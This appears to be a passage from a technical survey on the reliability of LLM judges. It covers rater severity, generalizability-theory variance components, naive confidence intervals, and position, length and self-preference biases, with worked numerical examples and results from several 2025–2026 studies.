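Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured severity in essay scoring. Twelve judges from four providers each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the judges' averages ranged from 30 points above the human scores (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding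 a constant to a judge's scores does not change the correlation.

This severity was not sampling noise, since lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 changed a judge's average by no more than 9 points. Updating the model from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points.

Severity matters most when scores have a pass mark. If the human scores are taken as correct, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. Adjusting the model's average score using 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%.

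The Rasch model fitted these data poorly. Infit values ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, probably because each judge gave all five sub-scores in a single call, so one overall impression influenced them all. Sunkavalli treats the model as a descriptive summary and checks its results against raw averages, which put the judges in the same order of severity. Raw averages are enough to identify the strict judges when every judge scores every essay, as here.

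A single severity value can also be too simple. On two of the four sets of English essays, all eleven judges were harsher on better essays than on weaker ones. On another set, the pattern was mostly the reverse.

Seventeen small open language models and eight people scored 1,600 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and Cong and colleagues fitted a separate many-facet model to each group's scores. The language models' scores separated the summaries with a reliability of 0.948, compared with 0.859 for the people. Part of that advantage comes from having more raters, since the omega formula gives a reliability of about 0.90 for eight such models.

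Despite this high reliability, the quality estimates from the two groups correlated at only 0.37. Both the judges and the human raters contributed to the low correlation. When the researchers kept only the seven largest models and the three expert raters, the rank correlation was 0.69.

Cong and colleagues also found that the summaries with the largest residuals were mostly different for models and people, with a rank correlation of 0.09. Models scored factual consistency less predictably than people did, and coherence more predictably. The models always chose their most likely output, so their residuals probably reflect stable differences between judges more than random noise.

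In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate up to 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. The questions came from a dataset that over 11,000 people had labelled. Severity in this study means reluctance to choose a more hateful category, so a judge with low severity flags comments readily.

The many-facet model showed a problem with the rating scale that agreement coefficients did not show. On a working scale, moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" has a higher threshold than moving into "agree". For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the language models' thresholds were out of order, so some middle options were not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The language models still agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76.

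Severity also depended on the prompt. When the researchers reversed the order of the ten questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to flag comments. The largest change was in GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing the next more hateful category fell by a factor of 1.84.

### Severity that the whole panel shares

In the many-facet model, only the difference between quality and severity affects the scores. Adding 1 to every judge's severity and 1 to every answer's quality leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The right values therefore can't be determined from the scores, and the analyst has to choose a zero point. Cong and colleagues set the average severity in each group to zero, so a panel of uniformly lenient judges would look neutral.

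Human scores can provide a zero point from outside the panel. On Sunkavalli's English essays, all eleven judges were stricter than the two trained human raters, by an average of 12% to 31% of the score range. If the average judge had been the zero point, seven of the eleven would have looked lenient. Sachdeva and Boudol used a scale fitted to human ratings and found that all nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person, which a scale fitted to the models alone could not have shown.

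Differences in severity between judges don't depend on the zero point. When Sunkavalli measured severity relative to the average judge instead of the human scores, the order of the judges and the 219-point spread stayed the same.

A shared preference is as hard to detect as shared leniency. If all but one of the judges reward length, longer answers get a higher estimated quality, and the judge that ignores length looks inconsistent. A method that weights judges by discrimination, as *AGORA* does, would then tend to give the better judge less influence. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a related model to pairwise comparisons and describes its hidden quantity as the panel's shared preference. It uses correct answers only to evaluate the results.

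A few human scores can correct shared severity. In Sunkavalli's tests on the Brazilian essays, the judges' typical error was 191 points without correction. Shifting each judge's average to match human scores reduced it to 167 with ten human-scored essays and to 160 with 100. Most of the remaining error came from disagreements about individual essays, which a constant shift can't remove.

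## Splitting score variance into its sources

Item-response models separate the quality of an answer from the severity of a judge. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in the 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, does the same for any condition an evaluator can vary, such as the prompt wording or the run. It calls these conditions facets and estimates variance components, the amounts of variance in scores that come from each facet and each combination of facets. A judge has no single reliability under this theory, because its scores may repeat well across reruns but badly across prompt wordings. An evaluator therefore has to specify which conditions the scores should hold across.

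### A score as a sum of effects

Suppose several judges score the same answers under several prompt wordings, more than once each. The theory writes every score as

score = μ + item + judge + prompt + item×judge + item×prompt + judge×prompt + rerun

Here μ is the average of all scores, and an item is an answer that the judges score. The item effect is the difference between that answer's average and μ. The judge effect is the judge's leniency or severity. Interactions are the effects of combinations that the separate effects don't explain. For example, the item×judge effect is +1 if a judge scores an answer one point higher than the judge's leniency and the answer's average would predict. The rerun term is the change from call to call. If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the variance of a single score, so each can be expressed as a percentage of that total.

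*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports a clear judge×prompt interaction. One judge, Gemma 27B, scored lower than the others when the prompt had no worked examples, but within their range under the other prompting strategies.

Severity alone leaves a judge's ranking of the answers unchanged, but an item×judge effect can alter it.

### Estimating the components from sixteen scores

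Take two judges that each score four answers twice, with one prompt.

| Answer | Judge 1, first run | Judge 1, second run | Judge 2, first run | Judge 2, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The overall average is 6. The answers average 8, 7, 5 and 4, and the judges average 7 and 5. The calculation starts with a "mean square" for each source, which is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary:

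- Rerun: every score lies 0.5 from the average of its two runs, so the mean square is 16 × 0.25 / 8 = 0.5.
- Item×judge: each of the eight two-run averages lies 0.5 from the value that the answer and judge averages predict. Each average covers two scores, so the mean square is 2 × 8 × 0.25 / 3 = 1.33.
- Item: each answer has four scores, so the mean square is 4 × (2² + 1² + 1² + 2²) / 3 = 13.33.
- Judge: each judge gave eight scores, so the mean square is 8 × (1² + 1²) / 1 = 16.

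A mean square also picks up the sources beneath it. The item×judge mean square, for example, would average 0.5 here even if the judges had identical tastes, because rerun noise alone moves the two-run averages. Subtracting the lower mean square and dividing by the number of scores behind each average gives the components:

| Source | Calculation | Component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | (13.33 − 1.33) / 4 | 3.00 | 52% |
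| Judge | (16 − 1.33) / 8 | 1.83 | 32% |
| Item×judge | (1.33 − 0.5) / 2 | 0.42 | 7% |
| Rerun | 0.5 | 0.50 | 9% |

The subtraction can give a negative estimate when a component is small, and analysts usually replace it with zero. The estimate of the judge component is unreliable here because it is based on only one difference between two judges.

Separating the item×judge and rerun components requires each judge to score the same answer more than once. With only one score per answer, the two would merge into a single line, because an unusual score could reflect either the judge's consistent tendency to score that answer high or low, or random variation in that call.

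### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in single scores that comes from differences between items. It is a special case of the decomposition with one facet besides the item. But its value depends on which facet that is and on whether the evaluator counts severity as error. The sixteen scores give three answers:

- Across reruns of the same judge, an item×judge effect repeats and so counts as signal. The ICC is (3.00 + 0.42) / 3.92, or 0.87.
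- Across judges, if only the ranking matters, the ICC is 3.00 / 3.92, or 0.77.
- Across judges, if the score itself matters, severity counts as error and the ICC is 3.00 / 5.75, or 0.52.

Yagubyan computed the ICC across 50 reruns of pointwise scores and got 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so error accounts for about 42% and 23% of the variance. With both judges pooled, Yagubyan attributes 55.3% of the variance to real differences in quality between questions and 44.7% to the judges' randomness. The 44.7% is higher than either judge's own error share, so it probably includes differences between the two judges. The 55.3% includes any bias that a judge repeats on every run.

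### Fixed and random facets

A facet is random if the conditions in the data stand for a larger set, such as all the reasonable ways to word a prompt, and fixed if the evaluator cares only about the conditions used. When a facet is fixed, some of the variance that would count as error counts as signal instead, as in the first of the three ICCs, where the judge was fixed.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) analyzes scores for 120 texts by thirty American college students of Mandarin. Each student wrote two stories from pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained people and seven language models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored every text from 0 to 6. The scores are meant to measure the student, and the task and the rater are facets.

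Whether the language models appear more reliable on stories or on emails depends on whether the task is treated as fixed or random. The usual inter-rater correlation uses one task at a time, which fixes the task, and it was 0.54 on stories and 0.65 on emails. With tasks treated as random, the values fell to 0.39 and 0.29. The models agreed better about any one email, but a student's score on one email was a poor guide to their score on another. This variation, the student×task component, was 0.433 for emails, larger than the 0.345 for students themselves. It counts towards reliability when the task is fixed but against it when tasks are random. The human raters' coefficients fell too, from 0.75 to 0.57 on stories and from 0.85 to 0.54 on emails.

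Benchmark questions can also be treated as fixed or random. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, which are treated as fixed, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions, with the benchmark's questions treated as a random sample. The common standard error, which is the standard deviation across questions divided by the square root of their number, suits generalized accuracy. It gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication.

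NIST splits score variance into variance between questions and variance within each question. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On word problems about simple tables, they were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. The reverse was true on formal fallacies. NIST's summary describes no judge component, so this split concerns noise in the tested models.

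It is harder to settle whether a judge is a fixed or a random facet. Song and colleagues treat their seven models as a sample of possible raters, although four are versions of ChatGPT and may score similarly. An evaluator who always uses one judge could call it fixed, but providers update and withdraw models, and Sunkavalli found that an update can change a judge's severity.

An evaluator who treats the judge as a random factor has to specify which judges could have been drawn. Anand used nine judges, including a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate that ran through another provider. With all nine, the reliability of one judge's scores on MT-Bench could not exceed 0.60, however many questions the benchmark had. Without those three, the limit was 0.80.

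A facet that never varies in the data has no component of its own, so the analysis assigns its effect to something else. When there is only one judge, its severity becomes part of the overall average, and its stable preferences for particular answers become part of the item component. Zhu demonstrates this with Claude Haiku 4.5, which checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists under one prompt. KR-20, a reliability coefficient for yes/no items, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for error-free ones. The near-match was partly luck, since errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But KR-20 has no term for the judge, so it can't show how much of its value the judge contributed. Varying the prompt wording would supply such a term, even for a judge that always gives the same verdict when the same prompt is repeated.

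### Messing's study of safety verdicts

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) varied several facets at once on AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as hate speech and violent crime. Four chat models each replied to 36 of its prompts, and Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 items. Three judges classified every item as safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures, producing 50,760 verdicts for about $12.

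In the April 2026 version, the item×judge interaction is the largest source of variance, at 43.9%, while prompt wording and temperature account for less than 5% each. In the November revision, the choice of judge itself accounts for 43.8%, item×judge for 16.7% and prompt×judge for 12.4%.

The two largest figures are nearly equal but measure different things. In April the judges disagreed about which items were safe, and in November they mainly differed in overall strictness. The April model treats judges as fixed and leaves their strictness out of the total, but that can't explain the whole difference. If the judge's own share were also left out of the November total, item×judge would make up about 30% of it, compared with 43.9% in April.

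The difference affects how to make a safety rate more precise. Disagreement about particular items averages out as items are added, and the April version projects that doubling the number of items would cut the variance by 38.7%. A strict judge remains strict on every new item, so under the November figures adding items would help much less than adding judges.

Reruns, by contrast, add less than 0.5% to the variance of the mean. Leaving out temperature, the variance of an average over *N* items, *V* prompt wordings, *M* judges and *R* runs is

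item/*N* + prompt/*V* + judge/*M* + item×prompt/(*NV*) + item×judge/(*NM*) + prompt×judge/(*VM*) + rerun/(*NVMR*)

where each name stands for that source's variance. Rerun noise has the largest divisor. Even with a single run, prompt and judge, 141 items reduce it to 1/141 of its size for one verdict. A judge can therefore be noisy on individual items and still give a stable average.

The percentages also depend on the scale of the analysis. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and most items received unanimous verdicts. When Messing analysed the log-odds of a "safe" verdict instead of the verdict itself, the item×judge share of the variance rose from 44% to 87%. The sources ranked in much the same order on both scales, but the percentages don't apply to a benchmark with a different share of unsafe items.

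### Why more items make naive intervals worse

A naive 95% confidence interval uses one judge and one prompt and counts only the spread across items as uncertainty. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* as the number of items *N* grows, but the error from the choice of judge and prompt stays the same.

Suppose scores vary across items with a variance of 1 and judges differ in severity with a variance of 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If one judge scores 25 items, the naive standard error, which ignores differences between judges, is 0.2, but the true standard error is √(0.04 + 0.04), or 0.28. A 95% interval built from the naive figure then contains the average that all such judges would give only about 83% of the time. With 100 items this falls to 62%, and with 400 to about 37%. The estimate improves slightly with each added item, but the interval misses more often because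 it narrows around that one judge's average.

In Messing's April version, naive intervals for the safety verdicts covered the target 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included the other sources. In a second application, where judges rated ideology on a five-point scale, the corresponding rates were 49% and 93%. In the November revision, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in these two applications, so the correct ones were roughly two to three times as large. An evaluator who only wants to estimate one judge's scores under one prompt can ignore this correction, because the judge and prompt are then fixed.

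### Why studies find different largest sources

Yagubyan varied little besides the run, so nearly all the error had to appear as rerun noise. Messing also varied the judge, the wording and the temperature, and reruns accounted for a negligible share of the error. The results differ partly because Yagubyan's 44.7% describes single scores, while Messing's 0.5% describes an average over many items.

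In their essay study, Song and colleagues found almost no difference in severity between the language models. Based on the published components, severity accounts for about 4% of the variance in story scores and none in email scores. The models had been given official scoring rules and sample texts at several score levels, which may have aligned their standards. The large error components were student×task for emails (31%) and the three-way combination of student, task and model (about 30% for both kinds of text). The student×task component partly reflects real differences in quality, because a student can write one email better than another. The three-way component includes rerun noise, because the analysis used only one score from each model for each text. Song and colleagues also report that the two human raters differed more in severity than the models did, but that estimate rests on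 a single difference between two people.

Prompt wording had little effect of its own in Messing's study, perhaps because a language model wrote the variants as close paraphrases, and Messing calls the estimate a lower bound. *Prompting Strategy Effects* compared whole prompting strategies, but strategy still explained only 1.2% of the variance overall, against 8.7% for the judge and 5.6% for the interaction between the two. The judge's share reached 43.8% for summaries. On mathematics, the interaction (29.7%) was larger than the judge's own share (22.2%), so the effect of a strategy depended heavily on the judge.

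Like reliability coefficients, the shares depend on how varied the material is. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts, and the rest came from the models that scored them. Anand measured whole AI systems instead of answers, and differences between systems made up 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in pointwise scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. The shares also depend on the choice of judges. When Messing tried other panels, the item×judge share was 60.6% with three leading commercial models and 28.3% with three open-weight ones.

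### Disagreement is not error

Variance components measure how much verdicts vary, but as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out, the accuracy of a vote also depends on whether those verdicts lean towards the correct answer. In the table of sixteen scores, the components are the same whether Judge 1 is two points too generous or Judge 2 is two points too harsh. As in item-response models, an error that all the judges share cannot be distinguished from quality.

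In Messing's study, three judges assessed which country each of 50 texts favoured, under 45 combinations of judge, prompt and temperature, and nine people labelled the texts for comparison. A single combination matched the human majority on 76.3% of texts on average, and averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80%. Accuracy was lower on texts where the verdicts varied more, with a correlation of −0.68. Part of this correlation is automatic for two-way verdicts, because when the combinations split evenly on a text, only about half of them can be right. The more informative finding is that the judges were usually right when they agreed, which Messing could establish only with the human labels.

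*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared 16 language models' ratings of primary-school mathematics lesson transcripts with how much the teachers' pupils learned over the year. The models agreed with each other more than with expert observers. When the paper split the squared gap between ratings and learning into components, the choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15%. Some of the rest must come from comparing a short transcript with a whole year of learning. But keeping only the ratings on which the models were unanimous made the match with learning worse.

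## Whether these measures can separate random noise from systematic bias

Rerunning a judge under fixed conditions shows only its random noise, because a bias affects each run in the same way. Researchers disagree about how much more an evaluator can learn without gold labels. Some argue that most biases have a trigger, such as answer order or prompt wording. If an evaluator changes only the trigger, a biased judge should change its verdicts more often than it does across plain reruns, and the difference measures the bias. Others, such as Zhu, reply that any number computed from verdicts alone also reflects the test set and every condition that stayed the same, so it doesn't describe the judge alone.

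### Comparing swaps with reruns

Position bias is the easiest case for the optimists, because swapping two answers leaves their quality unchanged. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer on 20% of pairs. On the other 80% it has a favourite, and each call returns that favourite with probability 0.9. If the evaluator reruns the judge without changing the order, the first group never changes and the second disagrees with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18:

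rerun disagreement = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 14.4%

If the evaluator swaps the answers between the two calls, every pair in the first group reverses, while the second group reverses as often as before:

order flip rate = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 34.4%

The 20-point difference is the share of pairs that position decided.

The subtraction also works when position only nudges the judge. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of picking A when A comes first and second, then for a single pair

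[*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)] − [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The first bracket is the order flip rate, and the second is the rerun disagreement rate averaged over the two orders. The calls must be independent, so caching has to be off, and the swap must change nothing else in the prompt. The reruns also have to cover both orders. For example, a judge might pick A on 50% of calls when A comes first and 10% when A comes second. If every rerun put A first, reruns would disagree half the time, the same rate as swaps, and the comparison would miss the position effect. Choosing the rerun order at random for each pair fixes this on average.

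The difference depends on the square of the position effect, so different kinds of bias can produce the same value. A 20-point difference could come from a judge that follows position completely on a fifth of pairs, or from one whose preference shifts by 45 percentage points on every pair. Squaring also makes weak effects hard to detect, since a 10-point shift on every pair adds only one point to the flip rate. The same shift would raise the share of calls that pick the first answer from 50% to 55%, so that share is more sensitive to weak effects. But it misses the bias of a judge that favours the first answer on half the pairs and the last answer on the rest, so an evaluator should compute both measures.

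### Stable judges with a position bias

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers at temperature 0, collecting about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. They measured position bias as how far the share of calls that picked the first answer was from one half. Two judges had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10: Qwen 3 8B (0.992 and 0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988 and 0.125).

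Those position-bias figures are probably too high. If a judge must pick one of the two answers, its position bias, measured as the distance between its share of first-answer choices and one half, can be at most half its order flip rate. Qwen's order flip rate was 18.9%, so its position bias could be at most about 0.095. Ties may have inflated the figures, because a judge that declares many ties picks the first answer on fewer than half its calls even if it favours neither position.

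Comparing swaps with reruns supports the finding anyway. The paper describes test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha, but the published values look like raw agreement between runs. For judges that ran three times, one minus the published value is about twice the flip rate, which is the ratio that raw disagreement has when three verdicts split two to one. On that reading, the MT-Bench results are:

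| Judge | Rerun disagreement | Order flip rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.8% | 18.9% | 18.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 12.2% | 11.0 points |
| Minimax M2.7 | 11.2% | 18.1% | 6.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | −0.4 points |

Qwen and Minimax flip about equally often when the answers are swapped. Most of Minimax's flips also occur when the order stays the same, but almost none of Qwen's do, so a swap test alone would wrongly suggest that the two are about equally sensitive to position. Opus shows no sign of a position effect. Across the 17 judges with both measurements, the average difference between the flip rates with and without swapping was 4.3 points on MT-Bench and 8.6 on JudgeBench, whose questions are harder.

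A strong bias can make a judge look more reliable. On an evenly matched pair, an unbiased judge picks A half the time, and reruns disagree 50% of the time. If a preference for the first answer raises the probability of A to 90%, reruns with A first disagree only 18% of the time. A bias that works against the judge's own preference makes reruns disagree more often. *Bias in the Loop* reports that on hard test-writing tasks, the judge's consistency across runs was often between the high 50s and the mid-70s in percent, depending on which bias the researchers had introduced. A bias can therefore change how often reruns disagree, but the disagreement rate doesn't measure the bias.

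### Reversals above 50%

An evaluator who has swapped the answers but never rerun the judge can still detect an order effect if the verdict flips often enough. Without an order effect, the order flip rate on a pair equals its rerun disagreement, 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. Independent noise alone therefore can't push the expected flip rate above 50%, even when averaged over many pairs. The limit also holds when ties are possible, provided only changes from one answer to the other count as flips.

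*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal rate above this limit. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers from the same families in both orders, and 55.4% of the 4,656 comparisons reversed. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. Overall, the judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time.

If a judge ignored the content and picked the first answer with probability *q*, it would produce a reversal whenever both calls picked the same position, which happens with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Gemma's rate corresponds to a *q* of about 0.88 and Yi's to about 0.63. Yi's result is less certain, because 53.4% of 1,164 comparisons is only 2.3 standard errors above 50%, even if every comparison is independent.

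Flip rates below 50% could reflect either random noise or position bias. Qwen's 42.1% could come from a judge with no position bias that picks its preferred answer on about 70% of calls, or equally from one that always picks by position on 42% of pairs and always picks the same answer on the rest. Rerunning the judge with the answers in a fixed order would distinguish the two.

Awuni and colleagues also measured judges' bias toward answers from their own model family. The obvious measure, how much more support a judge gives its own family's answers than other families' answers, mostly reflected which answers were better. It put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, and its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' estimated ability.

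The researchers therefore held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the other three, a gap of 7.6 points. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, also a gap of 7.6 points. The average gap over the four families was 6.7 points. This comparison needs no gold labels, because changing the judge doesn't change the quality of the answers. However, it can't detect a preference that all four judges share, or show whether a family's own judge is closer to the truth than the other three.

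### Pointwise scores and rating labels

A pointwise judge sees only one answer, but its prompt may still list the possible scores in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open-weight judges a five-point scale in ten different orders, arranged so that every score appeared twice in each position. A judge with no position preference would pick each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last option on 31.4% of calls and the first on 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first on 27.8% and the last on 16.8%. Changing the order of the options changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

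To separate the effect of removing this bias from the effect of averaging, the researchers also repeated one fixed order ten times. The average over ten different orders matched human scores better than the average over these repeats in eight of twelve comparisons, and was never significantly worse. Removing the bias may not explain the whole improvement, because the judges ran at temperature 0. Ten repeats of one prompt therefore give nearly the same score each time, while ten orders give ten somewhat different scores to average. Ten random orders did about as well as the ten balanced ones.

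*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared an order effect directly with rerun noise. Ten models rated the sentiment of 200 sentences from film reviews on a scale from very negative to very positive. The researchers reversed the numbering of the labels, which serves the same purpose in this classification task as swapping two answers does when a model judges other models' answers. For six of the ten models, at a temperature of 0.7, reversing the labels changed significantly more ratings than rerunning the same prompt did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed no ratings on a rerun and 10.5% after the reversal. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures were 13.0% and 14.5%.

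Wang and colleagues conclude that the remaining four models are also biased, because reversing the labels changed their ratings under greedy decoding. They assume that greedy decoding makes every rerun identical, but a hosted model's ratings may still differ between reruns, and they report no greedy reruns to check this. They also note that the confidence intervals for the flip rates all exclude zero, but this type of interval excludes zero whenever at least one rating changes. The evidence for those four models is inconclusive, and 200 sentences are too few to detect a difference of one or two points.

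*When Noise Fabricates Bias* tested judges for social bias and found that typos and informal spelling increase the measured bias, especially in judges that are sensitive to such changes. The paper does not rule out that the typos expose a real bias that clean text hides. Either way, a judge's bias measured on clean prompts may not match its bias on text from real users.

### Contradictions that lean one way

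The order of two answers should not affect which is judged better, but other triggers are less clear-cut. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, varied how many rules a judge reads at once. Six judges checked 500 conversations with AI models against 57 rules adapted from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Each judge checked the rules one per call and also all 57 in a single call. The researchers repeated each call to get five results, which they averaged.

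For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the two methods gave significantly different violation rates. Nearly all the differences were in the same direction, with judges reporting fewer violations when they read the full set. Random noise doesn't produce this pattern, because if the probability of reporting a violation were the same with both methods, verdicts would change from "violation" to "no violation" about as often as the reverse.

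A second result from the same study is weaker evidence of bias. Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent when its verdict on the whole set of rules differs from the strictest of its verdicts on each rule separately. The rate of inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57, but random noise would also make it rise. If each separate call wrongly reported a violation 2% of the time, the chance of at least one false report would be 4% with two rules and 68% with 57. The comparison of individual rules isn't affected by this accumulation of errors.

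The lean towards leniency shows that the number of rules affects the verdict, but it doesn't show which verdict is right. In one example on Liao and colleagues' project page, a passenger who feels "buzzed" asks whether to take over from a much drunker driver, and the AI model tells them to switch seats immediately. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this reply broke the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when given that rule alone, but that it encouraged safe behaviour when given all 57 rules. Either verdict is defensible. The researchers trained one judge to make its verdicts on the full set match its verdicts on single rules, and they note that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid. Either approach would remove the contradiction, but the resulting judges would apply different standards.

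### Why position is easier to isolate than length

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that swaps identify position bias if it is the judge's only bias. Their model gives each pair a preference strength θ and each judge a position bias β. The log-odds of picking A over B are ℓ₁ = 2θ + 2β when A comes first and ℓ₂ = 2θ − 2β when A comes second. Adding the two cancels the bias, and subtracting them cancels the preference:

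θ = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 4

β = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) / 4

Suppose a judge picks A on 90% of calls when A comes first and 50% when A comes second. Then ℓ₁ is 2.20 and ℓ₂ is 0, so θ and β are both 0.55. With no position bias, the judge would pick A 75% of the time.

In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, the method estimated a β of 0.01 for an unbiased judge and 1.40 for one built to favour the first answer. Ignoring ties, a judge with a β of 1.40 would pick the first of two evenly matched answers about 94% of the time. The method also detected an order effect in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on real summaries, though nobody knows the true size of that effect. BayesJudge combines the judge's verdicts with human ratings, but it needs only the swaps to separate θ from β.

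Zhang and colleagues also prove that evaluators lose information if they forbid ties. A 70:30 split between answers A and B could come from a rater who never considers them equal, or from one who considers them equal half the time but has to choose anyway. Forced choices can therefore make a judge look noisy when the two answers are close.

Under this model, position bias is also harder to detect on easy pairs. With a β of 0.55, a judge picks A from an evenly matched pair on 75% of calls in one order and 25% in the other, so swapping the order changes the verdict 25 percentage points more often than rerunning the same order. If A is much better and θ is 2, the judge picks A on 99.4% and 94.8% of calls, and the gap between swaps and reruns is only 0.2 points. Ayyagari checked for position bias by swapping answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and acknowledges that the quality gap could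 have masked the effect. Repeating the check on a few near-ties would show whether it did.

BayesJudge's θ measures what the judge prefers, including any bias toward length or style. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that no number of ordinary comparisons can separate such a bias from quality. Suppose a judge picks a long answer over a short one on 73% of calls, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. The long answer may be better by 1 with no length bias, the two may be equal with a bias of 1, or the short answer may be better by 1 with a bias of 2. All three explanations predict the same 73%, and the quality of every other answer can be adjusted in the same way to leave its predictions unchanged. Position bias can be separated from quality because the same two answers can be shown in either order, whereas each answer has only one length.

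To confirm this, the researchers fitted the model to 48 sets of real verdicts, assuming different values for the length bias. The model fitted equally well with every value, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Statistical corrections for length therefore depend on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. When the researchers built test answers for which this was true, Llama 3.1 8B identified 50% of the five best answers without the correction and 82% with it. On real summaries, where people also gave longer texts higher scores, the correction lowered the share of top summaries it identified from 52% to 43%.

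An evaluator can measure length bias by writing the same content in a short and a long version and having the judge compare them. The quality terms cancel if the extra words add nothing of value, which the evaluator has to assume. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate version in every such test. Evaluators can use the same method for any trigger that can be changed without changing the merit of the answer. Changing the order of the answers certainly meets this condition, but whether a change in length, tone or detail does is usually a matter of judgment.

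### The sceptical case

Zhu's main example is KR-20, the reliability coefficient for yes/no items from the previous section. For a checklist with *K* points,

KR-20 = [*K* / (*K* − 1)] × [1 − Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) / *s*²]

where *p*ⱼ is the share of answers that the judge credits with point *j*, and *s*² is the variance of the answers' total scores. The coefficient is high when good answers tend to get many points and bad ones few.

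Zhu built the science answers from known statements, so the correct verdict on every checklist point was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.522 and a perfect judge would have scored 0.523, so an evaluator who read the score as reliability would have rated them almost the same. For the error-free verdicts, the sum in the formula is about 2.5 and the variance is about 4.7, and both follow from how Zhu built the answers.

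In Zhu's simulation, KR-20 ranged from 0.01, when all answers had the same chance of containing each point, to 0.68, when their chances ranged from 10% to 90%. More varied answers could also hide a doubling of the judge's errors. KR-20 was 0.451 with 10% errors on one set of answers and 0.457 with 20% errors on a more varied set.

Systematic errors can raise KR-20. Claude Haiku 4.5 credited 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present, and its errors clustered in particular questions and answers. Errors that affect several points in the same answer look like real differences between answers, so the clustering offset the drop in KR-20 that scattered errors would have caused.

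Two other coefficients that need only one run have similar problems. The dependability index compares answers' scores with a pass mark, and it can be mistaken for the probability of a correct pass or fail. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 depending on the pass mark, although the judge was right on 90% to 96% of answers. For error-free verdicts, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.68. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was only 0.75 to 0.85 for the error-free verdicts, because it treats the ten checklist points as a sample from a longer list.

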